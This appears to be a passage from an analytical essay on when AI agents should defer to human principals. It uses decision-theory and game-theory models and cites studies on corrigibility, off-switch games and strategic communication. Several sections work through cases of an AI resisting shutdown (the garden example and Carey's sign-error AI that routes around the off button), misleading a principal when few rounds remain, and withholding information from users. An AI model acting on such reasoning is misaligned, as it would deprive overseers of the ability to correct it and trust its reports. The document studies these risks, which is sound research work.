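Even when the value of deferring is known, an agent may defer more or less than it should. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), small language-model agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects. They could consult a graph neural network that predicted a paper's subject from its content and citation links. The agents were asking rather than deferring, because they were free to ignore the prediction, but the largest agent gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases, it read the prediction without checking a separate score that indicates when the prediction may be wrong.

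When most of the linked papers shared the paper's subject, the network was right 71% of the time, while an agent that looked up the subjects of those papers instead was right 81%. For other papers, the network was at least as accurate on average as the alternatives, so following it was a sensible general policy. But choosing perfectly in each case between the network, the lookup and the agent's unaided answer would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points.

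That comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because Wang and Vemuri tested the lookup separately and the agent with the network couldn't use it. The agent could have checked the warning score or trusted its own reading of the paper.

The more capable agents were not more selective. Agreement with the network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. For papers linked to others on the same subject, the loss from following the network nearly doubled between the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the stronger model could get better results from the alternatives.

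The experiment tests whether an agent's deference follows the deference value Δ, and here it did not. It doesn't measure q, d or f for a human principal. The agents had instructions to consult their tools before answering, which may have encouraged them to follow the network. All these agents also came from one family of models, Qwen2.5, and were far smaller than today's leading models. Agents of similar size from two other families agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, but they were less accurate than the network, so disagreeing with it didn't help them.

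### If the gap grows

Suppose the AI in the clinical studies improved while the clinicians kept correcting the same share of its wrong answers and spoiling the same share of its right ones. The partnership would stop improving on the AI alone once the AI's error rate fell below about 14% in the colitis study and about 11.5% in the X-ray and colorectal studies. At an error rate of 1%, if correcting a wrong answer mattered as much as spoiling a right one, the clinicians would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to improve on the AI. In the table they are at most eight times as likely.

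Both shares would probably change as the AI improved, and studies at today's capability gaps can't show by how much. The AI's remaining errors would probably be harder for people to spot, which would lower d. But people might also learn to overrule the AI only when they were sure, which would lower f. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish how human and AI judgments would combine once AI systems are superhuman.

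Tests like these also use questions whose answers researchers already know, so they leave out errors that no expert can yet recognise. With only a few thousand questions, they can't show how often people would catch a disastrous act that an agent proposes once in 100,000 decisions, even though a veto's value may depend mostly on such cases.

There is less evidence about how a larger capability gap would affect the need to learn what people want. In the tests by Li and colleagues, every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score when the requests were reworded, and the stronger models lost about as large a share as the weaker ones. Most of that loss came from failing to do what users had said, which a more capable agent should be able to avoid. Greater skill is less likely to prevent losses from requirements that users never mentioned, unless the agent can find those requirements in the user's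 records or learns to ask about them.

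## What changes as the agent learns: repeated dealings and irreversible acts

An agent that works for the same principal for months can learn what she wants from her answers, orders and vetoes. The more it learns, the less it can learn from her next answer. It may consult her about everything at first and eventually stop consulting her at all. If it can foresee this, it may also have a reason to resist being shut down before it has finished learning.

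### How fast the need for answers fades

Suppose an agent's belief about an act's value starts as a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each observation of the principal gives it a measurement of that value, with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. After n observations the agent's uncertainty is

s = 1 / √(1 + n),

which is 0.5 after three observations and 0.25 after 15. If its best estimate is still 1 after 15 observations, the value of a perfect answer, by the formula given earlier, has fallen from 0.083 to about 0.0000018.

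But the estimate usually moves as the agent learns, and it may move towards 0, where the decision is close. Averaging over everything the observations might show gives a much slower decline:

| Observations | Uncertainty (s) | Average value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.0076 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.0012 |

An agent stops asking well before it is certain. If getting a perfect answer lowers the payoff by 0.01 and the estimate stays at 1, the agent stops asking after two observations, when the act still has a 4% chance of being harmful. Most people would want this from an assistant handling small decisions, but it is more worrying when the principal wants to shut the agent down.

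### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how an agent can want to learn from its principal without wanting to obey her. Suppose Rob is redesigning Alice's garden and wants whatever Alice wants. He thinks a lawn, vegetables and flowers are equally likely to be what she wants, and starts on a lawn. Alice reaches for the off switch. Rob concludes that she doesn't want a lawn, and now gives vegetables and flowers a 50% chance each.

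In this example, with invented numbers, the right kind of garden is worth 10 if Rob makes it and 7 if Alice makes it herself. The wrong kind is worth 0.

| Rob's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the lawn | 0 |
| Guess between vegetables and flowers | 5 |
| Plant half of each | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the garden to Alice | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out what she wants, then plant it | 10, less the cost of finding out |

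Without the last option, Rob would shut down willingly because, although it is the better gardener, Alice knows what she wants. Rob's willingness depends on compromises being poor. If planting half of each were worth 8, Rob would rather do that than shut down.

The last option removes Rob's reason to accept shutdown, as long as avoiding it and finding out what Alice wants reduce its payoff by less than 3 in total. Rob still gains from asking her, but loses by letting her stop it. Once it has learned all it can, her veto gives it no new information. Rob can foresee this from the start, so it resists now. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent that is unsure of its goal will respond to shutdown as if it were already certain of whatever it will eventually believe.

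If Alice's behaviour reveals something about what she wants, Rob can learn from it, even if designers try to make Rob's uncertainty permanent. If her behaviour reveals nothing, Rob has no reason to think she would choose better than it would, so it will average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result.

### When the agent learns the wrong thing

None of this harms Alice if she really wants vegetables or flowers, because she ends up with a better garden. Defenders of goal uncertainty can therefore reply that the argument is not a strong objection. If Rob's prior gives some probability to what Alice wants, Rob resists only when its evidence indicates that shutdown would be worse for her. If the prior leaves out what she wants, the problem is the prior rather than the learning.

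The reply is right about where the fault lies, but designers want an off switch mainly for when they have made such a mistake. Suppose Alice wants a pond, which isn't on Rob's list. Rob sees her admiring water lilies, becomes nearly certain that she wants flowers, and digs flower beds while she reaches for the switch.

Adding ponds to the list would fix this example, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the general problem is much harder. Even a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation wouldn't show what she wants, because some of her choices are mistakes. An agent that models her behaviour perfectly can only imitate her, mistakes included. To do better, it needs to know which choices to discard, and it can't learn that by predicting her choices more accurately. Most existing methods treat mistakes as random noise around good decisions,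 which Christiano thinks may work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city.

The main danger is that the agent settles on the wrong values as it learns, and then stops treating the principal's objections as evidence against them.

Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of assistance games, debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An assistance game is a model, like the off-switch game, in which both parties want what the principal wants but only she knows what that is. Russell objects that Yudkowsky's side assumes a prior that rules out the truth, which a designer should never choose. He adds that an agent whose final goal gives people 99.9% of the possible utility would still probably serve them far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky replies that the agent stops learning once information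 is worth less than what it must give up to get it, and that every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from human values.

The blog's author thinks they disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, and that seems right. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if a small error in the agent's goal causes a small loss, but it can cause a large one. Rob's list is missing only one item, yet Alice gets a garden worth nothing to her. Researchers are still developing the approach. *AssistanceZero* (2025) aims to improve methods for solving assistance games, which it presents as a way to avoid the incentives for deception in today's dominant training method.

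### A single wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove the incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. In one scenario, an AI chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth

2 − 52θ.

Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. An AI with this error calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the human orders.

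In 5% of cases the AI has the error and θ is 1, which causes a loss of 50 and contributes −2.5 to the expected utility. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected utility is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and the human would do better not to use the AI.

A shutdown button partway along the risky route doesn't help if the AI can decide whether to obey it. The faulty AI assigns a value of at least 2 to continuing and 0 to shutting down, so it treats the order as one of the human's occasional slips. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey, the human can order the safe route and then shut the AI down if it takes the risky one. This gives a utility of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can find a way around the point where the button works, it will take it.

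The size of the loss depends on Carey's numbers. With a 1% chance of error, the bad cases would contribute only −0.25 and the AI would be worth using, though a faulty AI would still ignore the shutdown order.

Carey also shows how a robot with a flawed model can pass the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the robot obeys the first few orders and checks whether its model fits them. Suppose the robot represents a good act and a bad one as the same act. The human keeps ordering the good act, and the robot passes because its model predicts every order. It then starts to act on its own judgment and does the bad act every time.

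### Many rounds, long plans and frequent questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, so an agent that shuts down gives up no later opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two possible acts, and in any round it can also stay on and do nothing. It proposes the first act, the principal orders it to shut down, and it correctly concludes that the first act is bad. But the second act has a fixed value per round, equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the agent stays on, proposes the second act and repeats it if she approves, its expected value is 0.5 × 99 = 49.5. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent ignores the order.

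Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the principal answer "wait", which rejects an act without ending the game. She then orders a shutdown only if no other act is worth proposing, so the agent has no reason to stay on. This works only if she uses the two answers correctly. If the agent thinks she may have ordered a shutdown by mistake, staying on looks better again, since the agent can do nothing for a while and lose very little.

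In the debate with Yudkowsky, Russell argues that an agent that only keeps observing is no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. But he points out that even an idle agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

Principals are also more likely to misjudge long plans. For example, someone with a 1% chance of misjudging each step of a 100-step plan will judge every step correctly only 37% of the time. An agent that knows this has more reason to override the principal. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the principal approve one simple act at a time. One reader of their post objects that small acts aren't always easy to judge, since nobody could tell whether an AI should send a particular bit over the internet.

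Approving each act separately also takes a lot of the principal's time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. If getting feedback has any downside, the best agent will sometimes act without asking, which counts as a failure to defer in the original game.

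They point out that their disobedient agents usually fail mildly. After a shutdown order, the agent tends to wait or look for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the principal rejected. This is reassuring only if the agent's uncertainty matches its evidence. Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she begs for chocolate, the AI may decide that she is embarrassed to admit her plain tastes.

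### Preferences that change or stay hidden

Milli et al. and Carey assume that the principal's preferences never change. Real preferences change, which can make questions valuable again. Suppose the value of an act to Alice drifts at random, adding 0.01 a day to the variance of Rob's belief, s². If Rob stops observing her when s is 0.25, it will be as uncertain after 94 days as it was at the start. If getting a perfect answer lowers the payoff by 0.01 and Rob's estimate is still 1, it should ask again after about four weeks.

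Changing preferences therefore give an agent a lasting reason to learn from its principal, although it may be able to notice the changes by watching her. They give it less reason to accept a permanent shutdown, because it can't serve her new preferences once it is off.

It may also be unclear which of Alice's preferences should count. The Astral Codex Ten post notes, in the first person, that goals vary over time and that one's best self may want something different from one's actual self. An agent that treats Alice's earlier wishes as the real ones could dismiss her new ones as lapses.

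Other preferences may stay hidden however long the agent watches. If Alice orders dessert every night, she may love dessert, or she may want to give it up and keep failing. Both explanations predict the same orders, so Rob could stay uncertain indefinitely. Arbital's argument still applies, though. If Alice's vetoes would reveal which explanation is true, Rob can learn it from a few of them. If they wouldn't, Rob gains nothing by waiting for them.

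An agent has a lasting reason to defer if new decisions keep raising questions that the principal's earlier answers don't settle. This may be common, because people sometimes make up their minds only when they face a specific proposal.

### Reputation

An agent may also engage with its principal because of how she will treat it later. This can matter even if the two share the same goals, because she may not be sure that they do. In an earlier example, a well-informed agent lost about 0.26 by deferring to an error-prone principal. It should still defer if acting alone would make her trust it less and it would lose more than 0.26 in later decisions as a result.

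Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Because that person can show reliability only through actions, they benefit from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when the person benefits from exploiting that reputation.

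For example, suppose that an agent with goals of its own earns 1 in each round in which it is honest with the principal. It can earn 4 in any round by misleading her, but if she finds out, she will never deal with it again. With nine more rounds to come, misleading her gains the agent 3 and puts 9 at risk, so it does better by being honest if the chance that she finds out is more than one third. With only two more rounds to come, it would mislead her even if she were certain to find out. A far more capable agent can probably hide what it does more easily, so concern for its reputation is less likely to keep it honest.

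If both of them know which round is the last, the principal has no reason to rely on the agent in any round. She expects it to mislead her in the last round, so she won't rely on it then. Honesty in the second-last round therefore earns the agent nothing, so she won't rely on it then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, note that in games like the prisoner's dilemma with any finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium has everyone defecting every time. They also explore an exception, in which cooperation gradually makes defection less attractive, so players may cooperate even in late rounds.

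A little doubt about the agent's motives can also prevent the collapse. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that reputations can form in a finite game once players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. If the principal thinks the agent might be one that is always honest, a dishonest agent can profit by imitating it. Suppose she gains 1 by relying on an honest agent and loses 1 by relying on a dishonest one. She will rely on the agent in the last round if she thinks it is more likely than not to be honest, so a dishonest agent has reason to behave well until then. A long record of good behaviour in minor matters is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act when a lot is at stake or when it no longer expects to need her.

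Reputation also requires the two to keep dealing with each other. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies repeated games in which the players' actions determine whether the game ends for good, and finds that this can prevent a long-term player from building a reputation. A principal who shuts an agent down at the first disagreement gives it little chance to prove itself. If an agent will soon be able to get everything it wants without the principal's trust, the game is in effect almost over, and the agent has little reason to protect its reputation.

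### Acts that nobody can undo

Even an agent that has learned much can have a strong reason to consult its principal before an irreversible act. Suppose a plan is worth 5 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Carrying it out without consulting is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05 on average, so the agent would do better to drop the plan, which is worth 0. If a reliable principal can stop the plan when it is bad, proposing it is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The deference value is therefore 4.95, minus any loss from delay.

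The principal doesn't need to be very reliable. If she never stops a good plan, the agent does better by proposing a plan than by dropping it, as long as she catches just over half of the disasters.

Suppose the agent could reverse the plan at the first sign of trouble, so that a bad plan would lose 10 instead of 1,000. Acting at once would be worth 4.85, and deferring would add at most 0.1, which might be less than the loss from even a short delay. As an agent becomes better informed, it should therefore stop seeking approval for reversible acts long before it does so for irreversible ones.

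Irreversibility also limits what an agent can learn by itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. To choose safely, the agent needs prior knowledge or advice from someone who knows.

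The agent may need that advice less often as it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that makes a long series of decisions and can ask a mentor what to do. They multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks accumulate. At a 0.1% risk per round, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a kind of policy that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the rate of asking can fall towards zero.

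The later paper, by Plaut and colleagues, adds the requirement that the agent also do its job well. Their agent usually follows an ordinary learning method, but asks for help when its situation is too unlike any in which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is considering. It also asks occasionally at random. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's, while the number of questions grows no faster than about

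T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this allows the agent to ask about 3% of a million decisions if n is 1, and about 53% if n is 10. With n = 10, the guaranteed rate would fall to 1% only over a run of about 10^44 decisions.

The formula gives an upper limit, so an agent might ask much less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent some data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. They acknowledge that their method isn't ready for practical use, partly because it assumes the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are.

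Matching a mentor's performance is a modest achievement for an agent far more capable than she is. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations, and the mentor still has to know which actions are safe. A principal who has never seen anything like the agent's plan may not recognise that it would cause an irreversible disaster, so her veto may offer little protection unless the agent can explain what the plan would do.

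## Telling the principal what the agent knows

When an agent explains its plan, the principal has a better chance of judging it. If they share a goal and can tell each other anything without using time or other resources, the agent loses nothing by explaining. If their goals differ, the agent gains from informing the principal only when she still controls something it cares about.

Suppose an engineer wants a town to build a flood wall. If the mayor decides the wall's height, he has a reason to tell her about the river. If he can build the wall himself, her beliefs about the river don't matter to him unless she controls something else he wants, such as his pay. As an agent grows more powerful, it may therefore have less reason to inform its principal, even though it knows more that it could tell her.

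If the mayor does decide, she has reason to doubt what the engineer tells her, because she knows he wants a higher wall than she does.

### Why the mayor can't believe exact reports

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provides the standard model of advice from a biased agent. The agent observes the state of the world and sends the principal a message, and she then chooses an act. The message is cheap talk, so she can't check it.

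In the simplest version, the right height for the mayor's purposes, ω, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and only the engineer knows it. He wants a wall b metres higher than that. If she builds a wall of height a, their losses are

mayor: (a − ω)²,
engineer: (a − ω − b)².

Suppose b is 0.1, the right height is 0.5, and the mayor builds whatever height the engineer reports. He will report 0.6. If she realizes this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, he will report 0.7. Whatever rule she uses to turn his reports into heights, he does best to report the number that makes her build 0.1 above the right height, so exact reports can't remain believable.

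### Why messages become intervals

The mayor can still believe the engineer about roughly how high the wall should be. Suppose the engineer says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.5. The mayor builds to the middle of the range he names, so "low" gets a wall of 0.25 and "high" gets one of 0.75. If the right height is 0.45, the engineer wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he says "high". He lies whenever the right height is between 0.4 and 0.5.

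If the dividing line is at 0.3, the engineer has no reason to lie. The mayor then builds a wall of height 0.15 or 0.65. When the right height is 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two. He prefers the lower wall when the right height is below 0.3 and the higher wall when it is above 0.3.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. Take two neighbouring intervals of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that meet at height t. The mayor builds t − ℓ₁/2 or t + ℓ₂/2, and at t the engineer has to find these equally good. His preferred height, t + b, must therefore be halfway between them:

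t + b = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4, so ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The engineer can be more precise about low walls because a low report goes against his interest. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have some length, so N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. With b = 0.25, it is 1 for two intervals, so talk carries no information.

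Crawford and Sobel prove that messages divide the states into intervals under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem. There are also less informative equilibria. For example, if the mayor ignores everything the engineer says, the engineer has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel show that before the agent observes the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

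With b = 0.1, the mayor's average loss is 0.083 if the engineer says nothing and 0.031 if they use two intervals. The engineer's average loss is always b² higher than hers, because her wall is on average the right height for her and therefore b too low for him. His loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041, so informing her reduces his loss by as much as it reduces hers.

But he doesn't always gain. If the right height is 0.4, he wants 0.5, which is what she would have built without any advice. Once she expects advice, he can only get a wall of 0.15 or 0.65.

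### A larger gap leaves more to say

If the right height could instead be anything from 0 to 10 metres, the mayor's range of uncertainty is ten times as wide as before, while the engineer still wants only 10 centimetres more than she does. Dividing all the lengths by ten gives the original problem with b = 0.01, and seven intervals now fit. The shortest covers about 23 centimetres of the 10-metre range and the longest about 2.6 metres.

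Talk now removes about 96% of the mayor's loss, up from 63% in the original problem. The size of the agent's bias relative to the principal's uncertainty limits how much talk can help. An agent that knows far more than its principal can therefore credibly tell her more, as long as its bias doesn't grow in proportion.

### Handing over the decision

The mayor could also let the engineer decide. He would build b too high every time, so she would lose b² and he would lose nothing. With b = 0.1 and a range of 1 metre, the average losses are:

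| Arrangement | Mayor's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Talk, with two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Engineer decides | 0.010 | 0 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegating to listening unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In this example we can find the exact limit. With N intervals, the mayor's loss is

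1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so delegating is better whenever talk can carry any information. When b is 0.25 or more, talk is useless, and the mayor loses b² if she delegates or 1/12 if she decides in ignorance. She should keep the decision if b is above about 0.29, the standard deviation of her own uncertainty.

Listening is therefore never her best choice in this model. Whenever the engineer's advice would be informative, she does better to let him decide. With a range of 10 metres, she should delegate to anyone whose bias is below about 2.9 metres. A larger knowledge gap makes his advice more informative, but it also strengthens the case for delegation. Once the engineer has the decision, he no longer has a reason to tell her anything about the river.

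A naive mayor who builds whatever height the engineer reports has in effect delegated the decision to him. When his bias is b = 0.1, she loses 0.010, which is less than a sophisticated mayor who discounts his advice would lose. So it is no disadvantage to be unable to second-guess an agent whose bias is small, but it is dangerous if the bias is large.

The mayor might instead keep a veto. Dessein finds that this typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose the engineer proposes a height and the mayor can either approve it or build a standard wall of 0.5 metres. If he always proposed the height he wanted, she would veto anything between 0.5 and 0.7, because the standard wall would suit her better. He therefore exaggerates to avoid a veto. In equilibrium, she vetoes every proposal between 0.5 and 0.9, and he proposes 0.9 whenever the right height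 is between 0.6 and 0.8. Her average loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 without the veto, and his rises from 0 to 0.005. The mayor makes no errors in reasoning, so the harm comes entirely from how her veto changes his proposals.

Dessein also shows that the principal sometimes does best by delegating to an intermediary. If the engineer's bias is 0.3, the mayor loses 0.083 by deciding without his information and 0.090 by letting him decide. If she gives the decision to a deputy with a bias of 0.15, the engineer's bias relative to the deputy is only 0.15. The engineer can then tell the deputy whether the right height is low or high, and the mayor's loss falls to 0.066.

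The case for delegation is weaker if the agent still has to find things out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he learns only which act is best for himself. But an expert who has to persuade someone else may investigate questions that matter equally to both of them, because he knows she will discount advice based only on what is best for him. Deimen and Szalay identify problems in which this happens and find that communication then works better than delegation. Their result matters less for an agent that already knows everything relevant.

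The principal can also share control. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, considers a principal and an agent who could each control one of two related activities. If the activities are complementary, giving the agent control of one can improve communication enough to make up for the loss of control. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best choice.

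### When the principal doesn't know the agent's bias

Dessein's comparison assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems. When the principal is uncertain about the bias, listening to the agent can again be better than delegating to him. Suppose the mayor is 95% sure that the engineer's bias is 0.1, but sees a 5% chance that he owns a concrete company and has a bias of 1. Her expected loss from delegating is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595.

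If the principal keeps the decision, the owner of a concrete company will always say "high". She allows for this by building 63.5 centimetres instead of 65 when she hears it, and her average loss is about 0.035. Listening is now better than delegating or deciding in ignorance.

In Herrmann and colleagues' framework, the principal may be uncertain about the agent's alignment (how close its goals are to hers), the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach. She should delegate if the agent's decisions on the problems it would face serve her better, on average, than her own decisions on the problems she would face. Those problems may differ because an agent with greater reach might, for example, be able to manipulate people or become involved in negotiations with much higher stakes.

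The earlier example of Bob, who has a hint about a box but a biased payoff, shows the trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Alice gets 2 on average by always opening the box herself. Bob would get her 2.33 if he had the hint and no bias, but his bias lowers that to 1.92.

In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability. Alice wouldn't open it herself, because its average value is −$12.50. Bob learns one amount that the box doesn't contain, and he weighs each gain or loss by its square root. If he decides, he opens the box in half the cases and earns Alice about $23 on average. So she should delegate to him if his fee is less than that, even though his attitude to money differs from hers. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but their score for Bob leaves out the fee.

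Delegating every possible decision requires much more. If the principal and agent have the same goals, she must trust its beliefs completely, meaning that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same. If their goals may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she must also come to share its preferences between acts once she knows its beliefs and goals.

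She can delegate a limited set of decisions without agreeing so completely. Suppose Alice thinks rain has a probability of 50%, and will soon be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Bob always gives rain a probability of 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. Whatever the price, Alice does at least as well letting Bob decide whether to buy as she would using her own 50% estimate. She would still disagree with some of his choices. If he said 60%, she would be certain of rain and would pay 90 cents for the ticket, but he would refuse.

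Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly could learn by experience when to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the best policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, since even one bad experiment may do more harm than the principal can accept.

### Claims the principal can check

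The engineer's difficulty disappears if he can prove what he says. Suppose he can either show the mayor a measurement that establishes the right height or withhold it. If the right height is 1, he shows it, because no other belief would get him a higher wall. The mayor then knows that an engineer who shows nothing has measured a lower height. An engineer who has measured 0.99 therefore shows that too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower height. In equilibrium he reveals every height, because she treats silence as a sign that hardly any wall is needed.

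The mayor then builds the wall that is best for her and loses nothing. The engineer loses 0.01, much less than the 0.041 he loses when she can't check his claims. A biased agent that can't decide for itself therefore gains from making its claims easy to check. This may be hard for a far more capable agent, because the principal may have no way to test its evidence.

### A principal who draws no inference

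So far the mayor has understood the engineer's motives perfectly. Garber and colleagues also analyse a principal who infers nothing from the agent's behaviour. When the agent asks for approval, she considers only her own observations and approves if the act looks good on average.

They give three reasons for studying this principal. Experiments suggest that people who can't agree on a plan beforehand usually think only one or two steps ahead. Her behaviour is also easy to calculate, unlike the best pair of plans for two perfect reasoners. Finally, she ignores even what a request for approval implies, so comparing her with one who considers it isolates the effect of communication.

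Giving the agent more information still never lowers the payoff. Giving more information to the principal can lower it, even though the two share the same goal. We can show this by changing one row of an earlier example, in which an agent has one of two types of code to run on a user's computer. Each type is equally likely, as is each version of the operating system:

| | Code A (works on every version) | Code B (works only on 2.0) |
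|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | +3 | −2 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The agent knows the code but not the version. Its best policy is to run code A without asking and to ask the user about code B. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses versions that start with 1 and approves versions that start with 2. Those are the right decisions for code B, and the expected payoff is 1.67. If she can see the full number, she also approves version 1.1, because running the code on that version is worth 0.5 on average. But the agent asks her only about code B, which fails on version 1.1, so the expected payoff falls to 1.33.

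A user who drew the right inference would realise that the agent was consulting her about code B, and she would refuse. If the user doesn't draw that inference, an agent that wants what she wants has a reason to hide the second digit from her.

### Why an agent with the same goal may withhold information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why an agent might restrict what its principal sees even when it shares her goal.

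Removing options may be the only way the agent can tell the principal something. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Some of them won't work with her other software, and only the agent knows which. If the agent can't send her a message, it does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She then chooses one of the remaining versions, which will work even if she doesn't know the agent hid anything.

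Hiding entries at random would leave the user less informed. But if she knows that the agent hides only incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the two can always achieve the best possible result with a policy that, taken as a whole, doesn't withhold information from the user. The agent also doesn't need to hide individual entries if it can tell the user what it knows, but Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them.

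The agent may also withhold information to find out what the principal wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand. If both are built for ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The agent can make one of them look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use that to choose for her later. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

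Finally, the principal may make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual gives the right setting's exact value, while a short summary identifies only which setting is right. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user makes more mistakes when less is at stake, as in the noisily rational model.

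With β = 1, a user who has read the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the right setting is worth 1, and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. Her average payoff is 3.86. If she reads only the summary, she treats the right setting as worth 4, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and averages 3.93. She does slightly better with the summary because she can't tell when the choice is unimportant, so she is careful every time.

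The gain is small and depends on this account of human error. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as harder to understand, but their calculation doesn't include that difficulty. Their first reason for withholding probably matters more for a very capable agent, which would have more private knowledge to convey.

A principal who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate beliefs when the agent hides things, although she will be less certain. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this behaviour interference instead of deception. If she doesn't know the policy, she can be misled, and she can't easily tell an agent that hides incompatible software from one that hides things for its own benefit.

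### When the principal can't understand

A principal may also lack the concepts she needs to use what the agent knows. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants but may help them only by giving them information. The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still can't escape a predator they know about. The humans also understand infectious disease but have no way to explain it to the ants, so when a fungus strikes, the ants die.

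Unlike ants, people can learn new concepts, and Conitzer accepts that they might understand a superhuman AI's reasons with enough time and help. But he sees no good reason to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important.

In the flood wall example, with a range of 10 metres and a bias of 10 centimetres, the engineer can credibly use seven messages, and the mayor's average loss is 0.33. If the mayor can tell only "low" from "high", her loss rises to 2.09, almost all of it because the messages are so coarse. If she lets the engineer decide, her loss falls to 0.01. With a large knowledge gap and a small bias, a principal can lose far more through her limited understanding than through the agent's different goals.

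But she can't rely on delegation to solve the problem. Delegation is safe only if the agent's bias is small, and she will find that bias harder to judge if she can't understand what the agent is doing.

### Language models as biased advisers

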